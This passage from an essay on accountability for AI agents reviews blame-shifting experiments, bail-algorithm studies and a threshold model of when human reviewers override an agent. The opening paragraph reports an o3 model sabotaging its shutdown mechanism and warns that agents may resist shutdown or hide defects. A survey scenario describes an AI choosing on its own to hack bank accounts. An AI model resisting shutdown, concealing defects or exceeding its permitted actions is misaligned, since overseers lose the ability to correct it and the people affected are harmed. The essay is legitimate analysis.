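Penalties may also not work on AI agents as intended. Desai and Riedl prefer technical limits to incentives because agents are software. DeBardeleben warns that an agent with a strong interest in its own survival might resist shutdown or hide its defects. Arbel and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. They use the experiment to argue that it matters what an agent counts as itself, but the result is at least as good a reason to hesitate before giving agents property to protect.

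Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned legal personhood for AI. Alexander and Caviola (2026), in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*, object to such bans because a narrow legal status might one day help hold advanced agents to account. They accept that personhood could also reduce human accountability, and think today's language models probably shouldn't have it. They point out that the bans do not address whether AI systems may run a corporation, which is itself a legal person. An A-corp might therefore be possible even in those states. The Missouri committee's bill would rule this out in Missouri by barring AI systems from serving as managers or owning property.

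If the retailer's refund agent were an A-corp, its AI manager would decide which sub-agents to authorize and which to stop. The human owner could presumably take back the master key, but an owner with only $10,000 at stake would have little reason to monitor the agent on a Saturday night.

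## Does shifting blame to a machine or a subordinate work?

Critics of a named-owner rule expect executives to arrange for someone else to take the blame. But the sponsor of the refund agent gains little by blaming the night-shift reviewer, the vendor or the agent itself if customers, directors and voters still hold the sponsor responsible.

Researchers have tested whether shifting blame works by asking people to judge, and sometimes to fine, someone who relied on another person or a machine. Handing over a decision completely can remove most of the blame, but making the decision oneself on a machine's advice seems to remove much less.

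### Handing an unfair choice to another person

The clearest evidence comes from *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), an experiment in which students in Zurich divided money in groups of four. Each group had 20 points to share, each worth about $2.40. One student, the dictator, could either split the points fairly, with five for each person, or give nine points each to the dictator and a deputy and one point to each of two receivers. The dictator could also leave the choice to the deputy, who could not refuse it. One of the receivers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

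Receivers took an average of 4.27 points from dictators who chose the unfair split themselves. When a deputy chose it instead, receivers took an average of 3.96 points from the deputy and 1.31 from the dictator, 69 percent less than when the dictator chose it. Delegating also earned dictators the most after punishment, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

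Bartling and Fischbacher suggest that receivers hold people responsible according to how much each person raised the chance of the unfair split. Based on the choices of the 36 groups, that chance was about 39 percent before anyone chose. Two in five deputies chose unfairly, so a dictator who delegated raised it only to 40 percent, and a deputy who chose unfairly then raised it to 100. By this measure the dictator has about 2 percent of the responsibility. But receivers gave dictators 25 percent of the punishment, presumably because a dictator who wanted a fair split could have chosen one.

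Other students played ten rounds, in new groups each time. Receivers punished delegating dictators no more in later rounds than in earlier ones, and dictators delegated more often.

The participants were anonymous students, and the receivers knew who had made the choice. The deputy also profited from being unfair, whereas the night-shift reviewer earns nothing from a wrong refusal, so customers might be less inclined to blame the reviewer.

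However, a subordinate can attract blame even with little choice. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl and Grossman (2013) ran a similar game in which the intermediary could choose only between two unfair splits. Receivers punished dictators who used this intermediary less than dictators who chose an unfair split directly. They also punished the intermediary more than when the dictator had chosen, although the intermediary could not have produced a fair split. This extra punishment disappeared when the intermediary could only start a random draw. Having a choice seems to attract punishment even when none of the options is fair. A reviewer whose job description gives them the "final decision" on large claims may attract blame in the same way.

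Using a subordinate only to deliver bad news can backfire. In *Shifting blame?*, Garofalo and Rott had either the decision maker or a spokesperson announce how the decision maker had divided the money. When there was room to shift blame, receivers punished both people more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Spokespersons were more likely to express regret, while decision makers were more likely to explain why they needed the money. Garofalo and Rott think receivers saw the regret as an attempt to shift blame. A chatbot that apologizes for a refusal it cannot change might annoy customers for the same reason, though the experiment did not involve a machine.

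### Handing the work to a machine

Some of the Zurich dictators could delegate only to a computerized die, which chose the unfair split 40 percent of the time. Receivers took 2.98 points from a dictator whose die chose the unfair split, compared with 4.64 from one who chose it directly. Delegating to the die therefore reduced punishment by 36 percent, about half the reduction from delegating to a human. Bartling and Fischbacher attribute this to people not holding chance responsible, which leaves only the dictator to blame.

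People expect an AI agent, unlike a die, to be good at something. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports an experiment with 149 people at a German university. Each participant solved ten logic puzzles, then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was another person for about half of them and an algorithm for the rest. The researchers had programmed the algorithm to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participant whose pay was at stake could raise or lower the chooser's pay by up to €4.

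Even after a wrong answer, participants gave an average of 8.53 units to someone who had relied on their own work and 12.96 to someone who had relied on the algorithm, a difference of about 44 cents. Someone who had relied on another person received only about 10 cents more than someone who had relied on their own work, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

Feier and colleagues conclude that machines may make punishment easier to avoid than human delegates do, but their figures don't quite establish this. They tested each kind of delegate against choosers doing the work themselves, but report no test comparing machines with human delegates. A rough calculation from their results suggests that, even if both protected choosers from punishment equally well, a gap this large would appear about one time in five.

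The experiment suggests that people can delegate to a machine without losing much credit. After a right answer, participants rewarded people who had used the algorithm at least as much as people who had used their own work. If the same were true in companies, a sponsor could use an agent to avoid blame without giving up credit for its successes.

Two differences may explain why human deputies protected dictators so well in Zurich while human delegates gave almost no protection in Germany. The Zurich deputies had deliberately taken money from other people, whereas the German delegates had only got a puzzle wrong. The German participants also could not punish the delegate, so any displeasure had to fall on the person who delegated.

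In many workplaces the machine only gives advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) asked 633 Americans to judge people who had either kept 100 points or kept 60 and given 40 to a charity. Each evaluator could spend up to 20 points of their own money to punish the person they judged, who lost three points for every point spent.

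People are punished less for a selfish choice if they were advised to make it, and more if they ignored advice to be generous. Evaluators spent an average of 5.41 points on punishing people who had been selfish without any advice, 4.34 (about a fifth less) on those who had been advised to be selfish, and 6.12 on those who had ignored advice to be generous. It made no difference whether the selfish advice came from a person or from GPT-4, an AI model from OpenAI.

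Leib and colleagues also asked evaluators to divide responsibility between the chooser and the adviser. Evaluators assigned 36 points out of 100 to an AI adviser and 38 to a human one, so the chooser received slightly more responsibility when the adviser was an AI. But they did not pay to punish the chooser more. Most of the other research on blame and AI relies on ratings like these, and small differences in ratings may not affect what people do.

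### An official who follows or rejects an algorithm

Legal scholars have worried that officials could use algorithms to avoid blame. *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* (Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy, 2024) tested this in two surveys of about 2,800 Americans. Respondents read about a judge who gives probation to a repeat drunk driver, who then kills a pedestrian in another crash. In some versions, the judge decides alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both have recommended probation or prison.

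Following the algorithm's advice did not protect the judge from blame. Respondents blamed a judge who followed it slightly more than one who decided alone, by 9 percent of the scale. They also blamed the algorithm, but this did not reduce the judge's blame. A third survey, of 1,423 people, found no significant difference, so the algorithm's advice probably had little effect on how much people blamed the judge. A probation officer's advice did not protect the judge either.

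The third survey suggests a possible reason. Respondents who read that the judge had followed the algorithm were more likely to think the judge should have relied on his or her own judgment, and those who did blamed the judge more. Respondents commented that judges "hold the office." Ozer and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because the statistical method behind it can make other influences look like a cause.

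Respondents in the surveys blamed the judge about equally for rejecting the algorithm's correct advice and for accepting its wrong advice, except for respondents with a lot of trust in experts. When the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, those who trusted experts most assigned about a third more blame than those who trusted them least. Reviewers with the authority to override an AI agent may fear that rejecting a correct recommendation will look worse than accepting a wrong one. Those whose superiors admire the system may therefore have more to fear from overriding it than those who answer to the general public.

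A judge is an unusual decision maker because the job is mainly to decide personally. People might expect less independence from the night-shift reviewer, although the reviewer's job description would lead them to expect more.

### The person who works beside an AI system

When nobody knows which member of a team made a mistake, a person may get more of the blame if their teammate is an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online studies with about 1,800 people. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against some applicants, but not which member was at fault. They then used a slider to divide the responsibility between the two.

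Participants assigned the human member 7 to 14 more points of blame, out of 100, when the teammate was an AI system than when it was another person. In the last study, observers gave the human 64 points when the teammate was an AI system and 55 when it was a colleague. People who imagined themselves in the job also blamed themselves more when the teammate was an AI system, giving themselves 56 points rather than 45. Participants saw the AI system as less autonomous than a human colleague, which accounted for about 44 percent of the effect in the study that measured it.

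This result is probably the closest experimental support for Elish's moral crumple zone, but the slider exaggerates the effect. Participants who think software cannot be responsible for anything have to give the points to the human, even if they blame that person only mildly. Participants also could not blame the manager who set up the team or the vendor who sold the system. Nyilasy and colleagues did not preregister their hypotheses, though the effect appeared in all four studies.

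Carro and Lagnado (2026) report what looks like the opposite in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. They asked British and American participants about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, and had them rate each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. When a user asked the system to make money and it decided on its own to hack the accounts, participants gave the system 74 and the user 50. When the user told the system to hack the accounts, they gave the system 47 and the user 87.

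So participants mostly blamed whoever had chosen the crime, but they still judged people more harshly than machines. When Carro and Lagnado reversed the roles, an AI system asked a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts. That person received a blame score of 94, 20 points more than the AI system had received for the same decision.

Both teams of researchers cite perceived autonomy as a factor, which largely reconciles their findings. The bank's AI system sounds like a tool that works within the bank's rules, while the hacking system plainly makes its own choice. If agents come to make more choices that are visibly their own, the people who work with them may be blamed less, even if their employer still expects them to catch every error.

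Participants also blamed the user less when the story included more parties. Those who read that a developer had released the system without testing its security blamed the user less than those who read nothing about a developer, but viewed the AI system about the same. Other participants read that the AI system had two parts, a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. In this group, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28 when the user had asked only for money. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could have blamed everyone fully.

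A company might then reduce the blame on its own staff just by describing its system in more detail, as "a planning model directing a third-party payment tool" instead of "our agent." The evidence for this is indirect, because Carro and Lagnado compared groups from separate studies, and the user in those studies was a person who typed a request, not a company that had put an agent in charge of its customers' money.

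### The organization and its vendor

A retailer's customers will mostly blame the retailer, and few will know the reviewer exists. The closest evidence comes from surveys about public bodies.

In *The effects of artificial intelligence and victims' deservingness information*, Tao, Wan and Wen (2025) asked 1,098 Chinese citizens about administrative errors. Respondents blamed the government less when an AI system made the error, or helped officials make it, than when officials made it alone. Telling respondents about the victims' deservingness increased the blame. This gives critics a reason to describe particular families when an organization would prefer to cite percentages.

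*Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision* (Alon-Barkat, Busuioc and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 2,483 people in the Netherlands about public bodies that had discriminated against citizens. Respondents held the bodies just as responsible when an algorithm had discriminated as when a human had. The two surveys differ in country and in the kind of failure, so we can't tell which difference explains the different results. Perhaps people see an administrative error as a malfunction that can happen to anyone, but expect an organization to prevent discrimination however it makes its decisions.

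The Dutch survey did find that respondents held a public body less responsible when an outside developer had built the algorithm than when the body had built it in-house. This supports the prediction that organizations will try to shift answerability to vendors. It also suggests a perverse incentive to buy algorithms, since a public body that buys one still decides whether to use it and on whom, but usually knows less about how it works than a body that built its own.

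The survey doesn't show that the vendor's customers choose to buy for this reason. Most organizations could not build a good AI agent themselves.

### Accepting blame, denying it and dismissing someone

In *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*, Miller and Reeves (2022) ran survey experiments about elected executives in real and invented crises. Executives who accepted responsibility kept more public support than those who blamed others, such as bureaucrats, because respondents thought better of their character. However, they would still have had more support without the crisis.

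This is encouraging, but a politician who accepts blame mainly needs voters' approval, while the sponsor's career depends on the board. If the sponsor says publicly that the refusals were the company's fault, customers may think better of the company, but their lawyers may also quote the statement. The board might admire the sponsor's honesty, or it might use the admission to decide whom to dismiss.

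Evidence from actual crises is less clear. In *Fighting Fires in Testing Times*, Hood, Jennings and colleagues (2007) studied exam crises in Scotland and England. In Scotland in 2000, nearly 17,000 candidates had missing or incomplete results. In England in 2002, examiners had apparently changed grade boundaries, and 1,945 candidates eventually received better grades. For about 100 days after each set of results, the researchers scored the blame in six newspapers, then tested whether ministers' responses predicted a change in blame the next day.

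Nothing the Scottish ministers tried had a detectable effect on blame. In England, seven of the twelve responses tested predicted a change in blame. Blame rose after two early denials, one of which came with an offer to re-mark some papers. It fell after five later responses, four of which included a practical remedy or an investigation. Some of these also included a denial, so we can't credit the remedies alone. The education minister's resignation had no measurable effect on the next day's coverage.

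Delegation did not clearly protect ministers either. England had several exam boards and a regulator between the minister and the exams, while Scotland had a single exam authority. Yet the English minister, Estelle Morris, resigned, and no Scottish minister did. Morris had dismissed the head of the regulator, who then made damaging allegations about ministers' involvement, forcing them to defend themselves again. An AI agent is a more convenient scapegoat than a regulator because it will not make public allegations after the retailer switches it off, though its vendor might.

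Two cases are too few to show that delegation is useless, and Morris might have lost the job sooner over the English failure without it. Next-day newspaper coverage is also a narrow measure. A minister may set up an inquiry to satisfy a parliamentary committee months later, and would not mind if the papers ignored it.

### Who is judging whom, and for what

These results conflict largely because the people being judged had kept different amounts of control over the decision. The Zurich dictators gave the whole decision away, and receivers mostly punished someone else, whereas the judge in the American surveys kept the decision and was blamed for it. At the retailer, the sponsor resembles the dictators and the reviewer resembles the judge, so the same arrangement could protect the sponsor from blame and leave the reviewer fully exposed to it, as critics of a named-owner rule fear.

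Whether shifting blame works also depends on the type of wrongdoing. People look for someone who meant to do harm, or at least chose to risk it, and a deputy who takes other people's money or an AI system that decides to rob a bank fits that description. A wrong refund decision is more like failing to solve a puzzle, which involves no intent to harm. But if customers came to suspect that the retailer had wanted the agent to refuse them, they would have little interest in blaming the reviewer.

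The evaluators are the weakest point in this evidence. Some had lost money in a game and others had read about strangers, but none was the boss of the person they judged. A board can ask for the approval forms and find out who set the agent's limits, so it should be harder to fool than a survey respondent who has read one paragraph. But the board may have approved the agent itself, in which case it would also benefit from an explanation that blames no one above the reviewer.

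None of these researchers told evaluators that an organization had named an owner in advance. Telling them might reduce the protection that delegation gives, because everyone would know that the sponsor had accepted responsibility for the agent. Or, as critics predict, evaluators might see a name and stop investigating. A researcher could easily test this by adding a sentence about a registered owner to half of the scenarios in a survey, varying how much power the owner had, and checking whether respondents noticed.

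### Whether executives think it works

Executives act on their expectations about blame, which can be wrong. In a dictator-game experiment in Zurich, 56 percent of dictators delegated when receivers could punish them, compared with only 17 percent when receivers could not. The dictators correctly expected delegation to protect them from punishment.

Officials who rely on algorithms may misjudge how the public will assign blame. Ozer and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky whose author suggests that judges follow an algorithm's lenient recommendations partly because they expect it to take some of the blame. If the public reacts as the American respondents did, those judges are wrong to expect this.

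People can also miss an opportunity to avoid blame. The German participants could have reduced their punishment by delegating to the algorithm, but they did not do so significantly more often than other participants delegated to a human.

The Zurich students who played ten rounds could see how receivers treated them and adjust. A sponsor may go through only one public failure in a career, and so has little chance to learn that the reviewer won't take the blame. Until then, a sponsor who wrongly expects the reviewer to take the blame has as much reason to keep the reviewer in place as one who is right.

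## Will people who can override an agent do so?

The night-shift reviewer also acts on expectations about blame. Suppose the retailer lets the reviewer pause the refund agent as well as change its recommendations on large claims. Customers benefit only if the reviewer uses that authority. A reviewer who expects more blame for wrongly overriding the agent than for wrongly approving its recommendation has a reason not to use it.

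### When it pays to approve a decision that looks wrong

In a simple illustrative model, an agent recommends refusing a claim, and the reviewer puts the probability that the recommendation is wrong at *q*. Refusing a valid claim and paying an invalid one do equal harm. The reviewer receives blame *Bo* for wrongly overriding the agent and *Bd* for wrongly approving its recommendation.

The expected blame is (1 − *q*) × *Bo* for overriding and *q* × *Bd* for approving. A reviewer who cares only about blame therefore overrides when *q* is greater than *Bo* / (*Bo* + *Bd*).

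If the two kinds of blame are equal, the threshold is 50 percent, which is also the best threshold for preventing harm because the two errors are equally bad. If *Bo* is 10 and *Bd* is 4, the threshold rises to 10/14, or about 71 percent. A reviewer who is 60 percent sure the agent is wrong then expects blame of 4 for overriding and 2.4 for approving, and so approves a refusal that is probably a mistake. Reversing the figures lowers the threshold to about 29 percent. A reviewer who thinks there is a 40 percent chance the agent is wrong will then override it, and will block many sound decisions.

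The retailer influences these figures, often without meaning to. Requiring reviewers to explain every override but no approvals, and listing overrides by name in a weekly report, raises *Bo*. A newspaper story about unfair refusals raises *Bd*. The chance that anyone notices the error also matters. A customer whose valid claim is refused will complain, but nobody may ever find out that the reviewer paid an invalid claim. If the product manager judged errors as most of Ozer and colleagues' respondents did, the threshold would be near 50 percent, but a manager who admires the agent would push it higher.

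Pausing the whole agent probably takes more courage than changing one decision. A mistaken pause stops every refund for a night, and everyone knows who ordered it, whereas several people share the blame for a failure to pause. If the blame for a mistaken pause (*Bo*) is 50 and the blame for a failure to pause (*Bd*) is 10, a reviewer who wants to minimize blame has to be 83 percent sure that something is wrong before pausing the agent. By then, the agent may have refused another thousand claims.

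Most reviewers also care about getting the answer right. If each error causes the reviewer regret *H* in addition to blame, the threshold becomes (*H* + *Bo*) / (2*H* + *Bo* + *Bd*). When *Bo* is 10 and *Bd* is 4, the threshold falls from 71 to 59 percent if *H* is 10, and to 53 percent if *H* is 50. Blame therefore distorts a conscientious reviewer's decisions less, but some distortion remains.

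### When the recommendation becomes the reference point

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) develops a fuller model with similar logic. In the model, an algorithm recommends either a safe option, such as jailing a defendant before trial, or a risky one, such as releasing them, and a person then chooses between the two. The recommendation provides information, but it also becomes the reference point against which the person judges errors. An error is worse for the person if they made it by going against the recommendation.

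McLaughlin and Spiess give two reasons why a bad result can be worse for people who rejected a recommendation than for people who followed it. The institutional reason is that rejecting a recommendation may trigger an audit or a public backlash if things go badly. The other is loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one values an equal gain. If people measure gains and losses against the recommended option, a bad result after rejecting it feels like a loss they brought on themselves.

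Suppose a judge bears a penalty of 10 for wrongly jailing a defendant and the same penalty for wrongly releasing one. Without a recommendation, the judge releases anyone whose chance of missing court or committing a crime is at most 50 percent. Now suppose the algorithm recommends jail, and wrongly releasing someone against that advice adds another 10 to the penalty. The judge will then release the defendant only if the chance is at most 10/30, or 33 percent. If the judge puts the chance at 40 percent after considering the algorithm's advice, the defendant goes to jail even though the judge thinks release would do less harm.

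A judge who is afraid to reject an algorithm's recommendation makes less use of their own knowledge. In one of McLaughlin and Spiess's examples, a person and an algorithm each see a different number drawn at random between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a person acting alone makes the wrong choice 25 percent of the time. With a simple recommendation from the algorithm, and no fear of rejecting it, the rate falls to 12.5 percent. For someone who never dares to reject a recommendation to play safe, it is 18.75 percent, so fear removes half of the improvement. McLaughlin and Spiess also show that in other settings, giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none.

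They propose that the algorithm should less often recommend the option people are afraid to reject, and should make no recommendation in close cases. The refund agent could pass doubtful claims to the reviewer with the relevant facts but no suggested decision, leaving nothing to override. This seems a good idea, but those claims would take longer, and the reviewer still has a target of 60 an hour.

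### Bail judges who could override with a few words

The best evidence that recommendations themselves affect decisions comes from Kentucky, where judges decide over the phone, in a few minutes, whether an arrested person must post money to leave jail. The state's risk tool was a points-based checklist, much simpler than an AI agent. Before June 2011, court staff could tell the judge whether it rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. A new law then added a recommendation not to require money from low- and moderate-risk defendants. A judge could override it by giving a reason as short as "flight risk."

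Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 cases and found that judges waived money bail more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants after the recommendations were introduced. The rate rose by 15 percentage points, from 31 percent, relative to high-risk defendants, who received no recommendation. The method of calculating risk did not change, so judges who already knew the ratings would have had no reason to decide differently if they had used the recommendation only as information.

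The law also required staff to mention the risk rating, which had been optional, so some of the increase could have come from judges hearing the rating for the first time. Albright estimated that judges had already been using the ratings in about 80 percent of cases. Allowing for this, the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cutoff, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 points, from 66 percent, for people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors, even though judges could easily tell without the tool that these defendants were low risk.

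This is the Kentucky study that Ozer and colleagues cite. Albright's explanation is that judges expected some of the blame to fall on the recommendation. That is plausible, but Albright inferred it from the pattern of decisions and did not measure blame. Judges may also have wanted to do what the legislature asked, or may have treated the recommended option as the normal one. The abstract Albright published with the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis is more cautious about the mechanism. It refers to "the cost of certain decisions" rather than liability.

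In the same figures, judges rejected the recommendation in roughly half of the cases where it applied, even after the increase. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) found that judges in Kentucky and Virginia differed enormously in how closely they followed such tools, and that the reforms had little or no effect on incarceration. The incarceration finding can be consistent with Albright's result, because some defendants can pay money bail and go home. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes a study in which Virginia judges at first changed their sentencing in response to a risk tool but later relied on it less. Deference in the first months may therefore be a poor predictor of later deference.

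Judges also override in the direction that exposes them to more blame. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports a randomized trial of another bail tool, the Public Safety Assessment. When judges and the tool disagreed, the tool tended to be harsher. A judge who cared only about blame would almost never reject harsh advice, since nobody can discover that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. In the threshold model, *Bd* for such a judge would be close to zero and the threshold close to 100 percent. So these judges evidently weighed something besides blame, perhaps the defendant's liberty or their legal duty.

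### Judges before an election

A better test of blame would vary scrutiny while keeping the judge and the algorithm the same, and elections come close to doing this. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges running for reelection in competitive partisan races were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterward. Defendants' pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the extra deference did little for public safety.

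Neither fatigue nor a sudden, temporary improvement in the algorithm easily explains this. However, the judges may have been trying to look tough, and the algorithm's recommendation may have happened to match. If they also became more willing to jail people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, toughness would be the better explanation. If they more closely followed recommendations both to jail and to release, it would look more like they were trying to avoid blame.

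### Managers who could blame their adviser

Company managers differ from elected judges, and one experiment tested managers directly. In *Managerial advice-taking*, Aschauer, Sohn and Hirsch asked 143 managers from German-speaking countries to forecast sales of medical walkers. Each manager received a forecast described as coming from either a human marketing expert or an AI, and could adjust it. The researchers deliberately made the advice poor by using a forecasting method that doesn't suit growing sales. Managers earned slightly more if their final forecast was accurate.

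A manager whose forecast was off by more than 10 percent had to write a justification, and the instructions warned that the board would question the manager's competence. But some managers did not have to write one if they left the advice unchanged. The same one-sided paperwork raises *Bo* at the retailer.

With a human adviser, the escape route reduced managers' average adjustment from 5.05 to 2.76 percent. The average forecast error rose from 17.0 to 18.4 percent, but that difference could easily be chance. With an AI adviser, the average adjustment changed little, from 5.18 to 5.99 percent. The evidence that managers treated the two advisers differently is just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.059), and only 23 managers with a human adviser and 33 with an AI had the escape route.

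This experiment is more informative about motives than the court data because it varied blame directly and measured how responsible managers felt. Managers who could blame their adviser felt less responsible whether the adviser was a person or an AI, but only those advised by a person made smaller corrections. Aschauer and colleagues think managers doubted that their superiors would accept blaming an AI. The experiment's rules excused managers in both cases, so that doubt would have had to come from their own workplaces.

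Among managers with an escape route, those who felt more comfortable interacting with the AI corrected it by 4.5 percent on average, compared with 6.9 percent for the rest. This result is also tentative, but it raises the possibility that giving the refund agent a friendly voice would make the reviewer less willing to overrule it, without making it more accurate.

Having to write a 200-character justification is a mild threat compared with losing a job, and some managers may just have wanted to avoid the typing. The researchers reply that a dislike of typing should have affected both groups equally. They also cite earlier work in which forecasters made fewer and smaller adjustments when they had to explain them in writing. A retailer that wants its reviewer to raise objections should probably also ask for reasons on a sample of approvals.

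### Promotions and dismissals

If people use algorithms to avoid blame, they should be more eager to hand over decisions about firing than about promotion. Maasland and Weißmüller (2022) tested this in *Blame the Machine?* with 288 graduate students and young professionals in Germany. Participants imagined running a company's IT department and had to predict the future performance of ten software engineers. They could make the predictions themselves or commit in advance to using an algorithm's. The company would use the predictions either to promote the best engineers or to dismiss the worst.

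Only 23 percent of participants chose the algorithm. The share was 25 percent for dismissals and 21 percent for promotions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting participants watch the algorithm make ten practice predictions had a larger effect, cutting the share who chose it from 30 to 15 percent. The algorithm was by design about as accurate as people, but participants who saw its mistakes lost confidence in it.

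Maasland and Weißmüller assumed that dismissals would carry more blame but did not measure it, and nobody in the experiment actually lost a job or had to face an angry colleague. Participants also chose whether to hand over a task in advance, which is different from rejecting a recommendation already on the screen. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against the idea that people defer to algorithms to avoid blame, and better evidence that people who have seen an algorithm fail want to decide for themselves.

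### Doctors and accepted practice

Doctors who override an algorithm risk a malpractice suit, which is a more serious penalty than having to write a justification. McLaughlin and Spiess note that a doctor who has harmed a patient can avoid a suit by showing that the treatment did not "deviate from accepted norms of practice in the medical community." They expect a bad result to draw more scrutiny if the doctor rejected an algorithm's advice. An insurer may object to an unnecessary test, but the patient is unlikely to sue over it, so a doctor should find it easier to override advice not to test than advice to test. Albright quotes a school therapist who asks "you're just going to let them go?" about a similar worry, ignoring software that rates someone as high risk.

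But the legal standard compares the doctor with other doctors, not with the software. A doctor departs from accepted practice by rejecting an AI system's advice to give the usual dose, or by following its advice to give an unusual one. In the second case, *Bd* may be higher than *Bo*. A doctor worried about lawsuits would therefore follow the system when its advice matches accepted practice and override it otherwise. That would waste the advice when the system has detected something that most doctors miss. The incentive could reverse if following the system became accepted practice.

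This argument is based on the legal standard. McLaughlin and Spiess use malpractice to motivate their model, but they do not measure how juries treat doctors or how doctors respond.

### A choice of one

People with the authority to override may also not use it because the interface gives them no worthwhile option. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second videos in which the drone got into trouble, such as bad weather. Six possible actions then appeared, and the participant had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. An AI system had grayed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one available, depending on the participant's group.

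In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always one of those left, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated how responsible they felt. Those with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt that they had known less and had done less to cause the crash. Participants with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt.

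The group given only one action also made the best and fastest decisions. Reducing the choice from six actions to four or two did not measurably improve accuracy. So in this experiment the support helped only when it removed the choice, which was also when people felt less responsible. A company may not be able to get both accurate decisions and a reviewer who feels responsible from the same interface.

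Participants rejected every action in under 2 percent of 2,800 decisions, and in 22 of the 700 decisions made with a single option. Faas and colleagues suggest this was because rejecting everything could not save the drone. The refund reviewer is in the same position if "reject" only returns the claim to the agent, which may then make the same recommendation. Rejecting a recommendation should have a useful result, such as sending the case to a person with time to investigate.

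The participants were not trained overseers, and no real crash occurred. The ratings also measure how responsible people felt, which may differ from how much others would blame them. Bystanders can punish someone who had no good option, as happened to the powerless intermediaries in Oexl and Grossman's experiment. A reviewer with only one button may therefore feel little responsibility beforehand and receive a lot of blame afterward, when it would be too late to make them careful.

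According to the paper's abstract, the number of options did not change how responsible participants held the AI, but the paper's results include a significant difference between the group given one option and the group given six. The finding about participants' own responsibility is much clearer.

### Blame, automation bias, fatigue and justified trust

If the night-shift reviewer approves 99 percent of the agent's recommendations, the reason could be fear of blame, automation bias, fatigue or justified trust. In the threshold model, fear of blame changes how sure the reviewer must be before overriding, while the other three affect the reviewer's estimate of *q*. Automation bias keeps *q* too low because a wrong refusal looks right to the reviewer. Fatigue also keeps it too low, because a tired reviewer doesn't look closely enough to become suspicious. With justified trust, *q* is low because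 the agent is usually right.

Psychologists have found automation bias in experiments on aviation and medicine, where people missed problems that the system missed or followed its advice despite contrary evidence. But the bias is not universal. Maasland and Weißmüller cite an experiment in which 130 business students gave a stock-price forecast less weight when they thought an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Experiments on public-sector decisions have had mixed results. Seeing the system make mistakes seems to affect whether people follow its advice, as it did in the personnel experiment.

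People who rarely override an algorithm may be right to trust it. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, an earlier paper by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90 percent of the bail judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it did not have and reacted less to striking events. Frightening judges out of overriding would therefore have improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

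That finding is also hard to explain by fear of blame alone. Judges who are afraid to override should do so only when they are very sure, and if their confidence is well founded, they should usually be right. Random overrides suggest that many judges were overconfident or had aims other than predicting misconduct.

Approval rates alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because all four produce many approvals. The retailer would also need to know what the reviewer believed. Suppose it plants 30 wrong refusals in the queue and asks the reviewer, in confidence, how likely each one is to be wrong. The reviewer rates 20 as probably wrong but overrides only eight of them. The 12 that the reviewer doubted but approved point to blame or something else that discourages overriding, while the ten that the reviewer never doubted point to automation bias, fatigue or a lack of information.

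To investigate the 12, the retailer could leave the reviewer's name off the weekly report for a month, chosen at random, and in another month keep the name but cut the override form to a single click. If overrides rise when the name is left off, the reviewer was probably afraid of blame. If they rise only when the form is shortened, the form was too much trouble for someone who has a minute per claim. The retailer would have to keep the ratings confidential, because a reviewer who expects the product manager to read them will give safe answers there too.

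To learn why the reviewer missed the ten errors, the retailer could have the reviewer judge some claims before seeing the agent's recommendation and others afterward. If the reviewer catches many more errors when judging first, automation bias is the likely cause. If fatigue is the cause, the reviewer should miss more errors late in the shift and fewer after a break, provided the claims come in random order. If the reviewer misses the errors even when rested and working without a recommendation, the claim file probably lacks the information needed to catch them.

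To tell whether the reviewer's trust is justified, the retailer would need evidence of the agent's accuracy. It would have an independent team decide a random sample of ordinary claims, then check whether the reviewer defers most on the types of claim where the agent is most accurate. The planted errors can't be used to measure how often the agent errs in normal work, because the retailer made them wrong on purpose.

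The sample would also help show the reviewer's threshold. A reviewer with sound judgment and a threshold of 71 percent should be right about 71 percent of the time even on the overrides they hesitated over. A reviewer who is right that often on hesitant overrides is probably approving other refusals that are more likely wrong than right. If only 29 percent of the hesitant overrides are right, the reviewer is blocking too much.

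## What organizations did when automated systems failed

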